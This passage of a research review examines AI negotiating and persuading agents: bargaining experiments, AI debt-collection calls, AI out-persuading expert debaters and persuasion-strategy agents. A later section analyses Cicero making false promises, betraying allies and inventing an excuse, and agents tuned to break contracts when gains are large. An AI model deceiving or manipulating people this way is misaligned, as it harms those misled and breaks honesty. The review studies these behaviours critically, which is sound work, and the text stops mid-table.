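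These rates are rough. Two people who counted lies in 96 of the transcripts agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.64), and GPT-5's counts had a correlation of 0.755 with the average of the two people's counts. Eight possible AI judges also agreed poorly with one another, and the judges from OpenAI counted slightly more lies by OpenAI's models than the other judges did. The ranking of models barely changed when Zhu and colleagues removed every judge's scores for its own company's models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

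Models that lied more tended to get slightly better results. In negotiations over several terms, a typical difference in lie rates between the two sides was associated with a difference of about 1.9 percentage points in their shares of the surplus. The lies may not have caused this, since a model that bluffs more may also make tougher offers. These negotiations were between models, and Zhu and colleagues don't report lie rates for the negotiations with students.

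### Bargaining without words

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested bargaining without messages, so it can show how much offers achieve by themselves but can't measure persuasion. In the experiment, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents. The other colours had a different private value for each player, from 10 cents to a dollar, so players could gain by trading chips that they valued less than someone else did. Each player could propose three trades per game, and the others could only accept or refuse. Players kept their gains from one of their two games, plus a $4 fee, and earned about $12 on average.

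The researchers then gave the same starting positions to language models and to Bayesian agents, programs that update their estimates of the other players' values after every decision. For example, a Bayesian agent might offer four green chips, worth $2, for five blue ones. Any player who values a blue chip at less than 40 cents would gain by accepting. If both players refuse, the agent infers that each values blue chips at 40 cents or more. It then looks for the proposal with the highest expected gain, given how likely the others are to accept.

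| Traders | Share of the largest possible gains | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80%, depending on the version of the game | Demanding proposals, often refused |
| GPT-4o | 62%, with three colours | Cautious proposals that left a lot for the other side, usually accepted |
| People | 59%, with three colours | Proposals closer to an even split, refused more often than GPT-4o's |

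People and GPT-4o did about equally well overall, but for different reasons. GPT-4o's generous proposals didn't lower the group's total when all three traders were copies of GPT-4o, because what one copy gave away, another received. A person trading with GPT-4o could have kept those gains. Qian and colleagues never had people trade with language models, so their experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a model's offers. It also used models from 2024, so it provides little evidence about how current ones trade.

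For *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (2026), Fu, Hanaki and Wang had 78 people in Osaka bargain over how to divide 100 points, worth 40 yen each, either with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The experiment took place in March 2026. One player made an offer, and if the other refused it, they switched roles, for up to three offers in total. Each delay reduced the first player's payoff by 40% and the second player's by 60%.

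If both players cared only about money, an opening offer of 16 points would be enough. In the third stage, the first player could demand almost all 100 points, which would be worth 36 to that player after two delays. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 points in the second stage, which would also be worth 36 to the first player after one delay. That would leave the second player 40 points, worth 16 to that player after the same delay.

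Almost nobody opened that low. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. Both people and GPT-5.4 were far more generous than the calculation suggests they needed to be. The business students in the property sale knew they were negotiating with an AI, so if they were also slightly less generous to a machine, GPT-5 did well despite a small disadvantage.

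In another version of the game, GPT-5.4's earnings could count towards another participant's pay. People then accepted 97.6% of its opening offers below 50 points, compared with 86.0% when its earnings went to nobody. Fu and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to accept an unfair offer from an AI if refusing might hurt a person. This matters because commercial agents usually bargain on someone's behalf.

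The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Each version had only 26 participants, and the main test treats their repeated decisions as independent. Participants were also not explicitly told that the AI's points could go to someone else, only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings. Some may have accepted because they thought they might benefit.

Persuasive language doesn't necessarily give a language model an advantage in bargaining. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers bargained with language models playing suppliers. In most conditions, the results resembled those of bargaining between people. The models got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Persuasive writing probably didn't produce this advantage, because the two sides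 couldn't chat.

People may also be able to negotiate without words. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human negotiators settled, on average, near the middle of a $10,000 range of possible prices, whether they could talk or only exchange numbers. Persuasion could still have affected individual negotiations, because the effects of good arguments from buyers and sellers could cancel out in the average.

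### Tough and friendly agents

A developer can change an agent's bargaining style just by changing its instructions. In three experiments in *Brave new procurement deals*, business students and professional negotiators played suppliers, and a chatbot based on ChatGPT played the buyer. The chatbot got larger discounts, better payment terms and faster deals with competitive instructions than with collaborative ones. But suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were happier with the outcome and were more eager to deal with it again.

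The instructions probably changed the chatbot's demands as well as its tone, so the experiments don't show whether the demands or the tone led to the discounts. A tough opening price in a polite message might have worked equally well and caused less resentment. The competitive chatbot also seems to have made suppliers more combative. Their messages became more like the chatbot's, which suggests they copied its insistent language.

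People's feelings about a negotiation are a poor measure of its result. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) varied an AI negotiator's traits in a user study. In a low-stakes negotiation, making the AI more transparent raised the points a language model awarded for the outcome but lowered people's ratings of how well they had achieved their goals. Transparency had no effect on the number of deals.

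### Calling people about their debts

The largest study of an AI trying to get something from people outside a laboratory concerns debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Chinese online lender's calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, in cases that began between April 2021 and November 2022. The borrowers' own money and credit records were at stake.

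The AI caller was much simpler than a current language model. It spoke in a recognisably synthetic voice, sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script. It usually asked for payment within two hours, then by the end of the day if the borrower wanted more time. It also warned about late fees, more calls and damage to the borrower's credit record. Human callers had templates but could depart from them.

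The researchers compared AI and human callers in two ways, one of which used the lender's cutoff for assigning debts. The lender permanently assigned the AI nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of unpaid principal, while people took over larger debts by the sixth day after the due date. Borrowers just below and just above the cutoff should be very similar, so a jump in repayment there shows the effect of the caller.

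The lender also ran a randomised experiment on some larger debts. The AI called half of the borrowers from the second to the fifth day, and people took over on the sixth. People called the other half from the start. The table shows how much less the lender collected when it used the AI, in percentage points of the overdue payment. The researchers discounted later repayments to allow for the delay.

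| Time since the due date | Small debts that stayed with the AI | Larger debts that began with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 4 | 9 |
| 5 days | – | 12 |
| 10 days | – | 2 |
| 30 days | 9 | 0.8 |
| About a year | 5 | 0.7 |

On the larger debts, human callers closed most of the gap within days, but a small part remained a year later. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also more likely to miss later payments. Among borrowers called only by people, 60% missed their next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those who had started with the AI, and the difference was still 1.3 points for the twelfth payment.

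Choi and colleagues checked whether any ineffective first call would do lasting damage. Borrowers who got their first call on a weekend, or from an inexperienced person, also repaid less at first, but they caught up within days. This suggests that something about the AI itself put borrowers off. But even these human calls worked much better than the AI's, so a person as ineffective as the AI might have done the same harm.

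### Why people collected more

The lender wanted the same overdue amount whoever called, and it offered to waive late charges only after ten days. The main terms were therefore nearly the same for all callers in the early comparison, unlike in the experiments with GPT-5. But the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the callers also differed in voice, flexibility and persistence, and one of them was a machine.

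Calling more often explains a small part of people's advantage over the AI. On the first day of calls, people called each borrower 29% more often than the AI did. Choi and colleagues estimate that the AI's longer waits between calls account for 1.7 of the 8.8 percentage points by which it did worse than people that day.

Social pressure explains some of the gap on later days. Human callers rang borrowers' emergency contacts, usually parents or colleagues, more often than the AI did. From April 2022, the lender made no such calls before the fifth day. The AI's shortfall by the fourth day then fell from 13.3 points to 9.4, so most of the gap remained.

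The AI's conversations were also shorter. In the first call that a borrower answered, they lasted 28 seconds on average, about half a minute less than those of human callers after the researchers adjusted for the time of day. Borrowers hung up within ten seconds about as often on the AI as on people, so the gap doesn't come from borrowers immediately refusing to talk to a machine.

The AI recorded a promise to pay in 44% of these calls, about 21 percentage points less often than human callers did. Part of this difference arose because the AI counted only promises to pay that day, while human callers also counted promises to pay the next day. But borrowers who had promised a human caller were also 20 percentage points more likely to have paid by the end of the same day than those who had promised the AI.

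A promise like this isn't binding, but promises to people seem to have had some effect. Among borrowers who spoke to a person, those who made a promise were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who didn't. With the AI, the difference was only 13 points. Borrowers who already intended to pay were probably more willing to promise, so these differences overstate the effect of promising. Still, the smaller difference for the AI fits the researchers' suggestion that people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine.

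The AI's weakness may be specific to unpleasant requests. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Luo and others in which AI callers sold an attractive loan renewal as well as proficient human callers did, if they didn't begin by saying they were AI. People need much less persuasion to accept a good offer than to pay an overdue debt.

A modern language model could answer more flexibly and speak in a more natural voice. One of the lender's software upgrades in late 2021 raised the amount collected in the first five days by about 3 points, but human callers then collected about 3 points less on the sixth day because the borrowers who were easier to collect from had already paid. Language models may also have a different weakness, since *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to concede more than human negotiators do.

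### Haggling in real markets

Companies already use agents for ordinary haggling. Fu and colleagues list Walmart's chatbots for negotiating with suppliers, the clothing retailer ASOS's bot for bargaining with customers, and Kong and colleagues' assistant on Xianyu. Wide use doesn't show that these agents bargain better than people would. Testing that requires a comparison in which similar customers or suppliers negotiate with a person, or with the same agent using different messages.

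In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded participants' own belongings, but the agents negotiated with each other, so the trades don't show how a person responds to an agent's messages.

An experiment on Xianyu comes closer to separating an AI's words from its other contributions. Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered a plan for 100 buyers to contact the sellers of 2,000 real listings. For each type of product, a buyer picks four listings and handles each in a different way, assigned at random:

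- the buyer bargains alone;
- an AI supplies information, but the buyer writes the messages;
- the AI supplies information and writes the messages, which the buyer sends unchanged;
- the AI supplies information and writes the messages, and the buyer edits them.

The study measures whether the seller lowers the price and by how much. If buyers get better prices when they send the AI's messages than when they use only its information, the information alone can't explain the difference. The sellers own what they are selling, so they don't have to play a role with invented costs.

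However, an AI-written message may contain a different counter-offer from the one the buyer would have made. Isolating the effect of the wording would require the AI to write its messages around a price the buyer had already chosen. The study's registration, from February 2026, lists April as the planned end of the bargaining and gives no results.

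## Why an agent's messages change minds

Persuasion experiments usually involve no offer, so they can isolate the effect of an agent's words, which most bargaining studies can't do. Researchers randomly assign some people to chat with an agent about a policy or a charity, and others to chat about something neutral. If the first group's views on the policy or charity change more, the conversation must be the reason.

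### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments of this kind, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, which means that they filed their plans before collecting the data. The AI models competed with 295 people:

- ordinary members of the public;
- winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament;
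- world championship debaters;
- professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for about an hour and a half and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. Listeners rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders to persuade by providing information.

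AI moved opinions by about 13.9 points more than a neutral chat did. It moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did when the researchers pooled their experiments, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Persuaders of the same type differed little from one another, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.7 points. No individual outperformed the AI.

The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. In a separate condition, the researchers limited the AI's messages to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages. The table compares each persuader with the unrestricted AI in the same experiment, so the debaters' gap differs from the pooled figure of 4.6.

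| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a message | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |

Coaching may have helped, but the 6.0 and the 4.1 come from different experiments, and the debaters had more experience by the later one. When the AI had to write less and more slowly, it did no better than the coached debaters, so the unrestricted AI's advantage over them came from writing more, writing faster, or both. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

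Under the limits, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points. If the starting level was 13.9 points, about 70% of the effect remained, even though the messages were less than a fifth as long. An agent that has to be brief could therefore still be about as persuasive as a coached debater.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it gave more information in each conversation. They measured this by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "Rents rose by 8% last year" would count as a claim, but "renters deserve better" would not. An automated system found the claims and checked them by searching the web.

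The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the limited AI about 12. The researchers also compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 conditions, which covered both people and AI models. The number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect (R² = 0.89). On that scale, going from 10 claims to 20 predicts the same gain as going from 20 to 40. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and people was too small to distinguish from zero.

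Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. Limiting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned, each by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only six or seven. They also rated the limited AI as more human-like, but this evidently didn't make up for the lost information.

Still, the correlation is much weaker evidence than the experiment on speed and length. Nobody assigned the number of claims at random, so persuaders who made more claims may have differed in other ways, such as how clearly they wrote. Listeners could end a chat early, so someone who was already changing their mind might have stayed longer and heard more claims. Averaging also removes most of the differences between listeners, so an R² of 0.89 across 13 averages doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why any one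 person changed their mind.

By contrast, the researchers assigned the speed and length limits at random, so those limits must have caused the drop in persuasion. But the limits changed more than the number of claims. A direct test of claim density would vary only the number of claims and keep message length and timing the same. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words, which makes it less likely that length alone was responsible.

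Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and counting only the accurate ones lowered the R² to 0.75. Listeners' suspicions that their partner had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05).

It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. Listeners might also take a long list as a sign of a strong argument, in which case even padding the list with weak claims would work.

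Confident wording is another possible explanation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had AI models and people try to talk quiz takers into particular answers. Part of the AI's advantage was associated with words such as "completely" and "totally". But in Hackenburg's experiments, the AI used fewer of these words than people did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its advantage.

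### From opinions to actions

Accepting a deal is an action, and people don't always act on their opinions. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave listeners a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The persuaders were Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. The AI was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

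Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. This is a large effect on a real choice, but people were deciding what to do with a pound they had only just received. Canvassers might also do better outside a text chat, because tone of voice and rapport could help them.

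Information may matter less for actions than for opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. In the later of two experiments, the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers also compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective way to get signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

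Across the eight strategies, effects on opinions did not correlate significantly with effects on signing. This is a weak test, because there were only eight strategies and their effects on signing were all within 7.5 points of one another. The mismatch may have arisen because, in the petition study, opinions moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

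A negotiator needs both kinds of change. A seller who already likes the price may need only a push to say yes, and planning the handover together might provide it. To get a seller to accept a lower price, the negotiator has to change what the seller thinks the desk is worth or what they could get for it elsewhere, which is closer to changing an opinion.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions 5 to 10 months after the original conversation.

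| Persuader | Effect just after the chat | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI's remaining effect is small but statistically significant, while the human persuaders' effect is not statistically significant. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered its listeners another £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable influence on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered these follow-ups.

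If persuasion fades, that matters less in a single negotiation than in politics, because a buyer needs the seller to stay convinced only until they agree. It matters more when the two sides will deal with each other again, because a supplier whose enthusiasm has faded can still see in the contract what they gave up.

### A companion who gives way

An agent could also influence a listener through a third party. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with an AI persuader. Most of them were joined by an AI companion called Yuu, a fellow listener that began by raising doubts. Yuu came to agree with the persuader in the third of five rounds for some participants, but never did for others. Some also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

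After a friendly chat with their companion, Yuu, participants changed their attitudes by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale if Yuu gave way than if Yuu held out. When Yuu gave way without chatting first, the change was 0.43 points smaller than with the chat. Participants' acceptance also rose sharply in the round when Yuu gave way.

This looks like conformity, but participants who talked to the persuader alone did not differ significantly in attitude change from those whose companion gave way. They changed their attitudes by 0.36 points more than those whose companion held out. The experiment therefore shows that a stubborn companion makes persuasion harder, but not that adding an agreeable one makes it easier. The sharp rise in the third round may have been partly a recovery, since Yuu's early doubts had left participants less convinced than those who had no companion.

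The closest equivalent in a negotiation would be another buyer who visibly accepts the seller's price. A real buyer might well be persuasive, but if the seller's agent controlled that buyer, it would be a shill.

### Choosing an appeal for the listener

An agent may need different arguments for a willing listener and a reluctant one. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a list of 31 strategies from psychology, economics and communication research, including asking for something small first, setting a deadline and pointing out what other people do. Before writing each message, the model interpreted the conversation and chose a strategy. The researchers compared this agent with versions that had ten strategies or none, in conversations about donating to charity.

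| Listener's attitude at the start | No strategies | 10 strategies | 31 strategies, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very keen | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Keen | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Undecided | 45% | 80% | 89% |
| Reluctant | 25% | 64% | 81% |
| Refuses to donate | 8% | 34% | 50% |

The table shows how often the listener agreed to donate. Keen listeners nearly always agreed whatever the strategy, but the choice of strategy made a large difference with the rest. Reluctant listeners responded best to evidence that the charity was trustworthy, to questions about whether they knew it, and to appeals to consistency. With listeners who refused outright, only small requests and emotional appeals had a measurable effect, and it was slight.

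However, GPT-4o also played the listeners. People only read the finished conversations, and preferred those from the 31-strategy version to those from the ten-strategy version in 72.5% of comparisons. The longer list may not explain this preference, because about 84% of the model's messages used one of five strategies that were also on the shorter list. Nozue and colleagues conclude that the model did not adapt its strategies well to the situation.

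These results reasonably support finding out what a listener thinks before choosing an argument, but they don't show that a model can do this with people. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, o3 asked few questions and persuaded people anyway.

### What carries over to negotiation

The listeners in the policy experiments lost nothing by changing their minds, whereas a seller who believes a buyer's claims may lose money and knows that the buyer profits from being believed. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators or salespeople might do better than the persuaders they tested. They also suggest that people might have an advantage in face-to-face negotiations, where rapport and standing may matter more.

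The quiz study came closer to these conditions. Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers and warned them that their partner's advice might not be helpful. They chose at random whether the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and they paid human persuaders for succeeding. When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, persuaded quiz takers 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. Even with money at stake and a reason to be suspicious, quiz takers were right only 55% of the time when Claude was misleading them, compared with 70% on their own.

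But Claude's lead over the human persuaders, about 13 points at the start of the quiz, shrank by about one point with each further question. It shrank mainly because of questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed its advice 61% of the time, down from 73%. Confidently rejecting a human persuader's wrong answer made almost no difference. The quiz takers who rejected Claude's wrong answers may have known more to begin with, but that should have affected the results for human persuaders too. A negotiating agent that makes one unconvincing claim may therefore be less persuasive afterward.

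A sales conversation can also steer people's choices. In one version of an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people picked a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. But picking one of several books is different from agreeing to pay more for a book.

The best evidence on how arguments affect a price comes from bargaining between people. Maaravi, Ganzach and Pazy (2011), in *Negotiation as a Form of Persuasion*, had people play the buyer of an apartment. The seller asked every buyer for $190,000, and also told half of them that the apartment was unique, in a renovated building with an elevator, and near a nice park. All the buyers had already read a description of these advantages and of drawbacks such as the lack of parking, but only some could still see it when they replied.

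| Average counter-offer | Price alone | Price with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer could still see the description | $147,279 | $139,737 |
| Buyer could no longer see it | $136,867 | $145,429 |

Giving reasons cost the seller about $7,500 when the buyer had the drawbacks at hand, but gained the seller about $8,600 when the buyer didn't. The researchers think an argument prompts people to look for counterarguments. Buyers who had the drawbacks at hand wrote more counterarguments when the seller had given reasons. Each difference is only borderline statistically significant, but the evidence that the two differ from each other is stronger.

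When 43 pairs of people negotiated the sale of a factory by email, the side that made the opening offer also got a worse price, on average, if it gave reasons for that offer. When the seller opened, the price averaged 22.1 million shekels with reasons and 24.4 million without. When the buyer opened, it averaged 21.5 million with reasons and 19.9 million without.

Giving reasons may still help an agent. The apartment seller repeated facts that the buyer already knew, whereas the listeners in the policy experiments felt they had learned something. A new and relevant fact, such as a good inspection report, is harder to argue with. But 37 claims could be too many in a negotiation, because the other side is looking for weak points and each claim might supply one. In Diplomacy, too, giving reasons had no clear link with success once researchers allowed for how much players wrote.

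Messages may also matter less when both sides can calculate what a deal is worth. When Liang and Xu prevented their AI negotiators from sending messages, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell only from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the possible surplus that the negotiators captured, ignoring delay, fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. These were language models bargaining with each other over exact numbers, so people who are unsure what something is worth may be easier to sway.

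Long messages have another drawback in negotiation, because they can reveal the sender's position. A buyer who explains that the desk must arrive before Monday gives a good reason for fast delivery, but also shows the seller that the buyer can't wait. *MAGPIE* (2025) measured such leaks in negotiations between AI agents whose instructions didn't mark which facts were sensitive. GPT-4, now an old model, fully disclosed 11.0% of its private information and partly disclosed or hinted at another 48.8%. An agent that tries to persuade by supplying as much information as possible would have to leave out its own limits and deadlines.

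A negotiator that says less can still reveal its limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists other clues, including how quickly the negotiator replies, how large its concessions are and how they change from round to round. A buyer who raises an offer by $5, then $2, then $1 seems to be nearing their limit, whatever they write.

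## Honesty, deception and disclosure

The simplest way for a negotiator to hide its limit is to lie about it. If developers reward an agent only for the deals it gets, nothing in the training discourages lying. The cologne buyer paid much less after making a false claim about its maximum. A lie can hurt the agent later only if the other side finds out and can do something about it.

### The dispute over Cicero

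Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to, mainly through a rule that Cicero writes about the move it currently plans to make. Mike Lewis, one of the developers, went further and wrote that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

*AI Deception* disputes both statements, using transcripts of Cicero's games. It divides an honest commitment into two parts: the speaker has to mean it when making it, and then has to keep it. The transcripts include failures of both kinds, and one false statement that wasn't a commitment at all:

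- Playing France, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of military units, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- In the same game, Cicero and Germany decided to invade the North Sea. Cicero then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
- Playing Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
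- After a technical fault had kept Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero won the game as France with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. These messages were selected, and *AI Deception* doesn't estimate how often Cicero sent messages like these or compare it with the people it played. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of what Cicero's design allowed than of how honest it was on average. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' later games, Cicero broke commitments less often than people did.

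### How a sincere promise can end in a betrayal

Cicero could have planned to keep its agreement with England when it made it, and still attacked later. The transcript doesn't include the planner's calculations for that game, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose keeping the peace is worth 0.17 to Cicero, while attacking England is worth 0.24 if Germany joins in and 0.12 if it doesn't.

1. At first, the planner puts the chance of German help at 20%. Attacking is worth 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.144, so Cicero plans to keep the peace. It agrees to England's terms, and the message matches the plan.
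2. Germany sends a friendly message. Cicero replans after every message, and the chance of German help is now 70%. Attacking is worth 0.204, which is 0.034 more than peace.
3. Cicero's preference for acting consistently with its conversations is too weak to stop the change. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, it was worth only about 0.0075.
4. The next message to Germany follows the new plan, so Cicero proposes an attack on England.
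5. At the end of the turn, Cicero plays its latest plan.

Each message from Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing agent, was accurate when sent, which is all that Meta's rule requires. An honest commitment also involves keeping the agreement or telling the other player that the plan has changed. Cicero's design requires neither, and England, another player in the game, suffers as a result.

### What replanning does not explain

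The promise about the North Sea is harder to defend. *AI Deception* argues that Cicero can't have changed its plan, because it had already arranged the attack with Germany when it reassured England. A single plan to attack is much more likely than two reversals in a row, each at a convenient moment, though Cicero replans so often that it could have switched to defending England and then back again.

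A false promise could still have come from parts of Cicero other than its planner. An intent lists orders, so it can't express a conditional promise such as "I'll defend you if anyone invades." The orders it lists for later turns only imitate what people would do. Intents therefore left much of what the language model wrote to England unconstrained, and the model was trained on messages from people who often hide their attacks. The developers used their lie detector to clean only the labelling model's training data, so the language model was still trained on the liars' messages.

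The value filter may have made Cicero's messages less honest. Bakhtin and colleagues built it partly to stop Cicero from revealing its plans to an opponent. If one draft warned England about the attack and another reassured it, the planner would have predicted a stronger defence and a lower score for Cicero after the warning, so the filter would have been more likely to discard the honest draft.

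Cicero's language model must have produced the excuse about the girlfriend because people write such things. The planner chooses orders, and no order in Diplomacy corresponds to a phone call. Cicero's explanation to Russia probably also came from the language model. The planner may have predicted a Russian attack, but it passes the language model only its orders, not its reasons for choosing them.

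### What counts as deception

If lying requires knowing that a statement is false, it is unclear whether Cicero ever lied. *AI Deception* avoids the question by defining deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a system deceives if its behaviour forms a regular pattern that people would call deceptive in a human, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals.

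By this standard, a habit of making agreements and dropping them could be deceptive even if every message was sincere. The North Sea promise is easier to call deceptive because the belief it created was false from the start. A single excuse about a girlfriend is hardly systematic, but it was part of a wider pattern, because Cicero was imitating people in games where nobody had told the other players that it was an AI.

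The definition is so broad that *AI Deception* also applies it to a poker program that bluffs and to language models that repeat common misconceptions from their training text. Bluffing is part of poker and lying is part of Diplomacy, so calling an agent deceptive in this sense doesn't show that it did anything wrong. But Meta defended Cicero by saying that it was largely honest, not that the rules allow lies.

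Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a commitment by Cicero's plans when it makes the commitment or by its later actions. Meta's claim is reasonable for Cicero's statements about its current orders. But it is misleading for a player deciding whether to leave a border undefended, who needs to know what Cicero will do at the end of the turn. The phrase "never intentionally backstab" is worse, because Cicero's planner selects an attack on an ally whenever the expected gain is large enough.

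### Punishing broken agreements

A developer could make an agent keep its word by removing the forbidden moves from its options once it has made an agreement. Kramár and colleagues built agents like this, but cheats beat them easily until the researchers gave them a way to respond. They tried two. Some agents refused to make any more agreements with it for the rest of the game. Others also tried to hurt it, by choosing the action with the highest value of

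own chance of winning − cheat's chance of winning

Suppose one move gives the victim a 20% chance of winning and the cheat 30%, while another gives them 18% and 15%. Subtracting the cheat's chance from the victim's gives −10 for the first move and +3 for the second, so the victim picks the second, lowering its own chance by two percentage points to lower the cheat's by fifteen.

Refusing to deal with agents that broke agreements reduced their advantage and sometimes eliminated it, but retaliating against them worked better. When the researchers tuned a cheating agent to face retaliation, it kept its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to punish it.

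This agent kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts, depending on the type of contract. When it cheated, it waited on average until about turn 82 of 101 with one type and turn 93 of 110 with the other. It won about 53% of the games in which it cheated, although it chose moments when it was already in a good position. Overall, it won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the agents that retaliated.

Punishment led agents to keep almost all their agreements, but they broke the few others when it mattered most. A low rate of broken promises, such as Cicero's, doesn't rule out a betrayal that decides the game. Retaliation also harms the player who retaliates, and Kramár and colleagues found that agents could have an incentive to stop retaliating. Their study involved no people, and the agents exchanged formal contracts, so they never had to argue about what another player had promised.

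The results from Diplomacy apply better to promises about future actions than to claims about private limits, because retaliation can't discourage a lie that nobody discovers. In Diplomacy, the victim sees the broken promise as soon as the players reveal their orders. But a shop that sells a bottle for $30 may never learn that the buyer would have paid $56.

### How much deception buyers tolerate

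In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) studied a case between these two, in which buyers can learn from experience. They entered agents in GLEE, a competition in which programs play economic games against a changing pool of opponents. In the persuasion game, a seller offers a buyer 20 units, one at a time. The seller knows whether each unit is good or bad and tells the buyer whether to buy it.

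The researchers' seller followed fixed rules, with no language model choosing its moves. It always recommended good units. For each game, the researchers randomly set the share of bad units that it also recommended to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They assigned 7,391 games this way and registered the main tests in advance.

The benchmark is the same reasoning that the judge uses in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. Let p be the share of good units, v the value of a good unit and c the price, and assume that a bad unit is worth nothing. If the seller recommends a share q of the bad units, a recommended unit is good with probability p/(p + (1 − p)q). Buying is worthwhile if this probability times v is at least c, which means that q can be no higher than

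p/(1 − p) × (v/c − 1)

If half the units are good, the price is $1 and a good unit is worth $3, the result is 2, so the seller can recommend every unit and a rational buyer should still buy. If a good unit is worth only $1.50, the result is 0.5, so a rational buyer stops buying once the seller recommends more than half of the bad units.

Even in the first case, the buyer loses from the deception. With an honest seller, the buyer would pay $10 for ten good units and gain $20. With a seller that recommends everything, the buyer pays $20 for ten good units and ten bad ones, and gains only $10.

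The table shows what happened when the seller recommended every unit instead of only the good ones.

| Situation | Predicted change in the share of units sold | Observed change |
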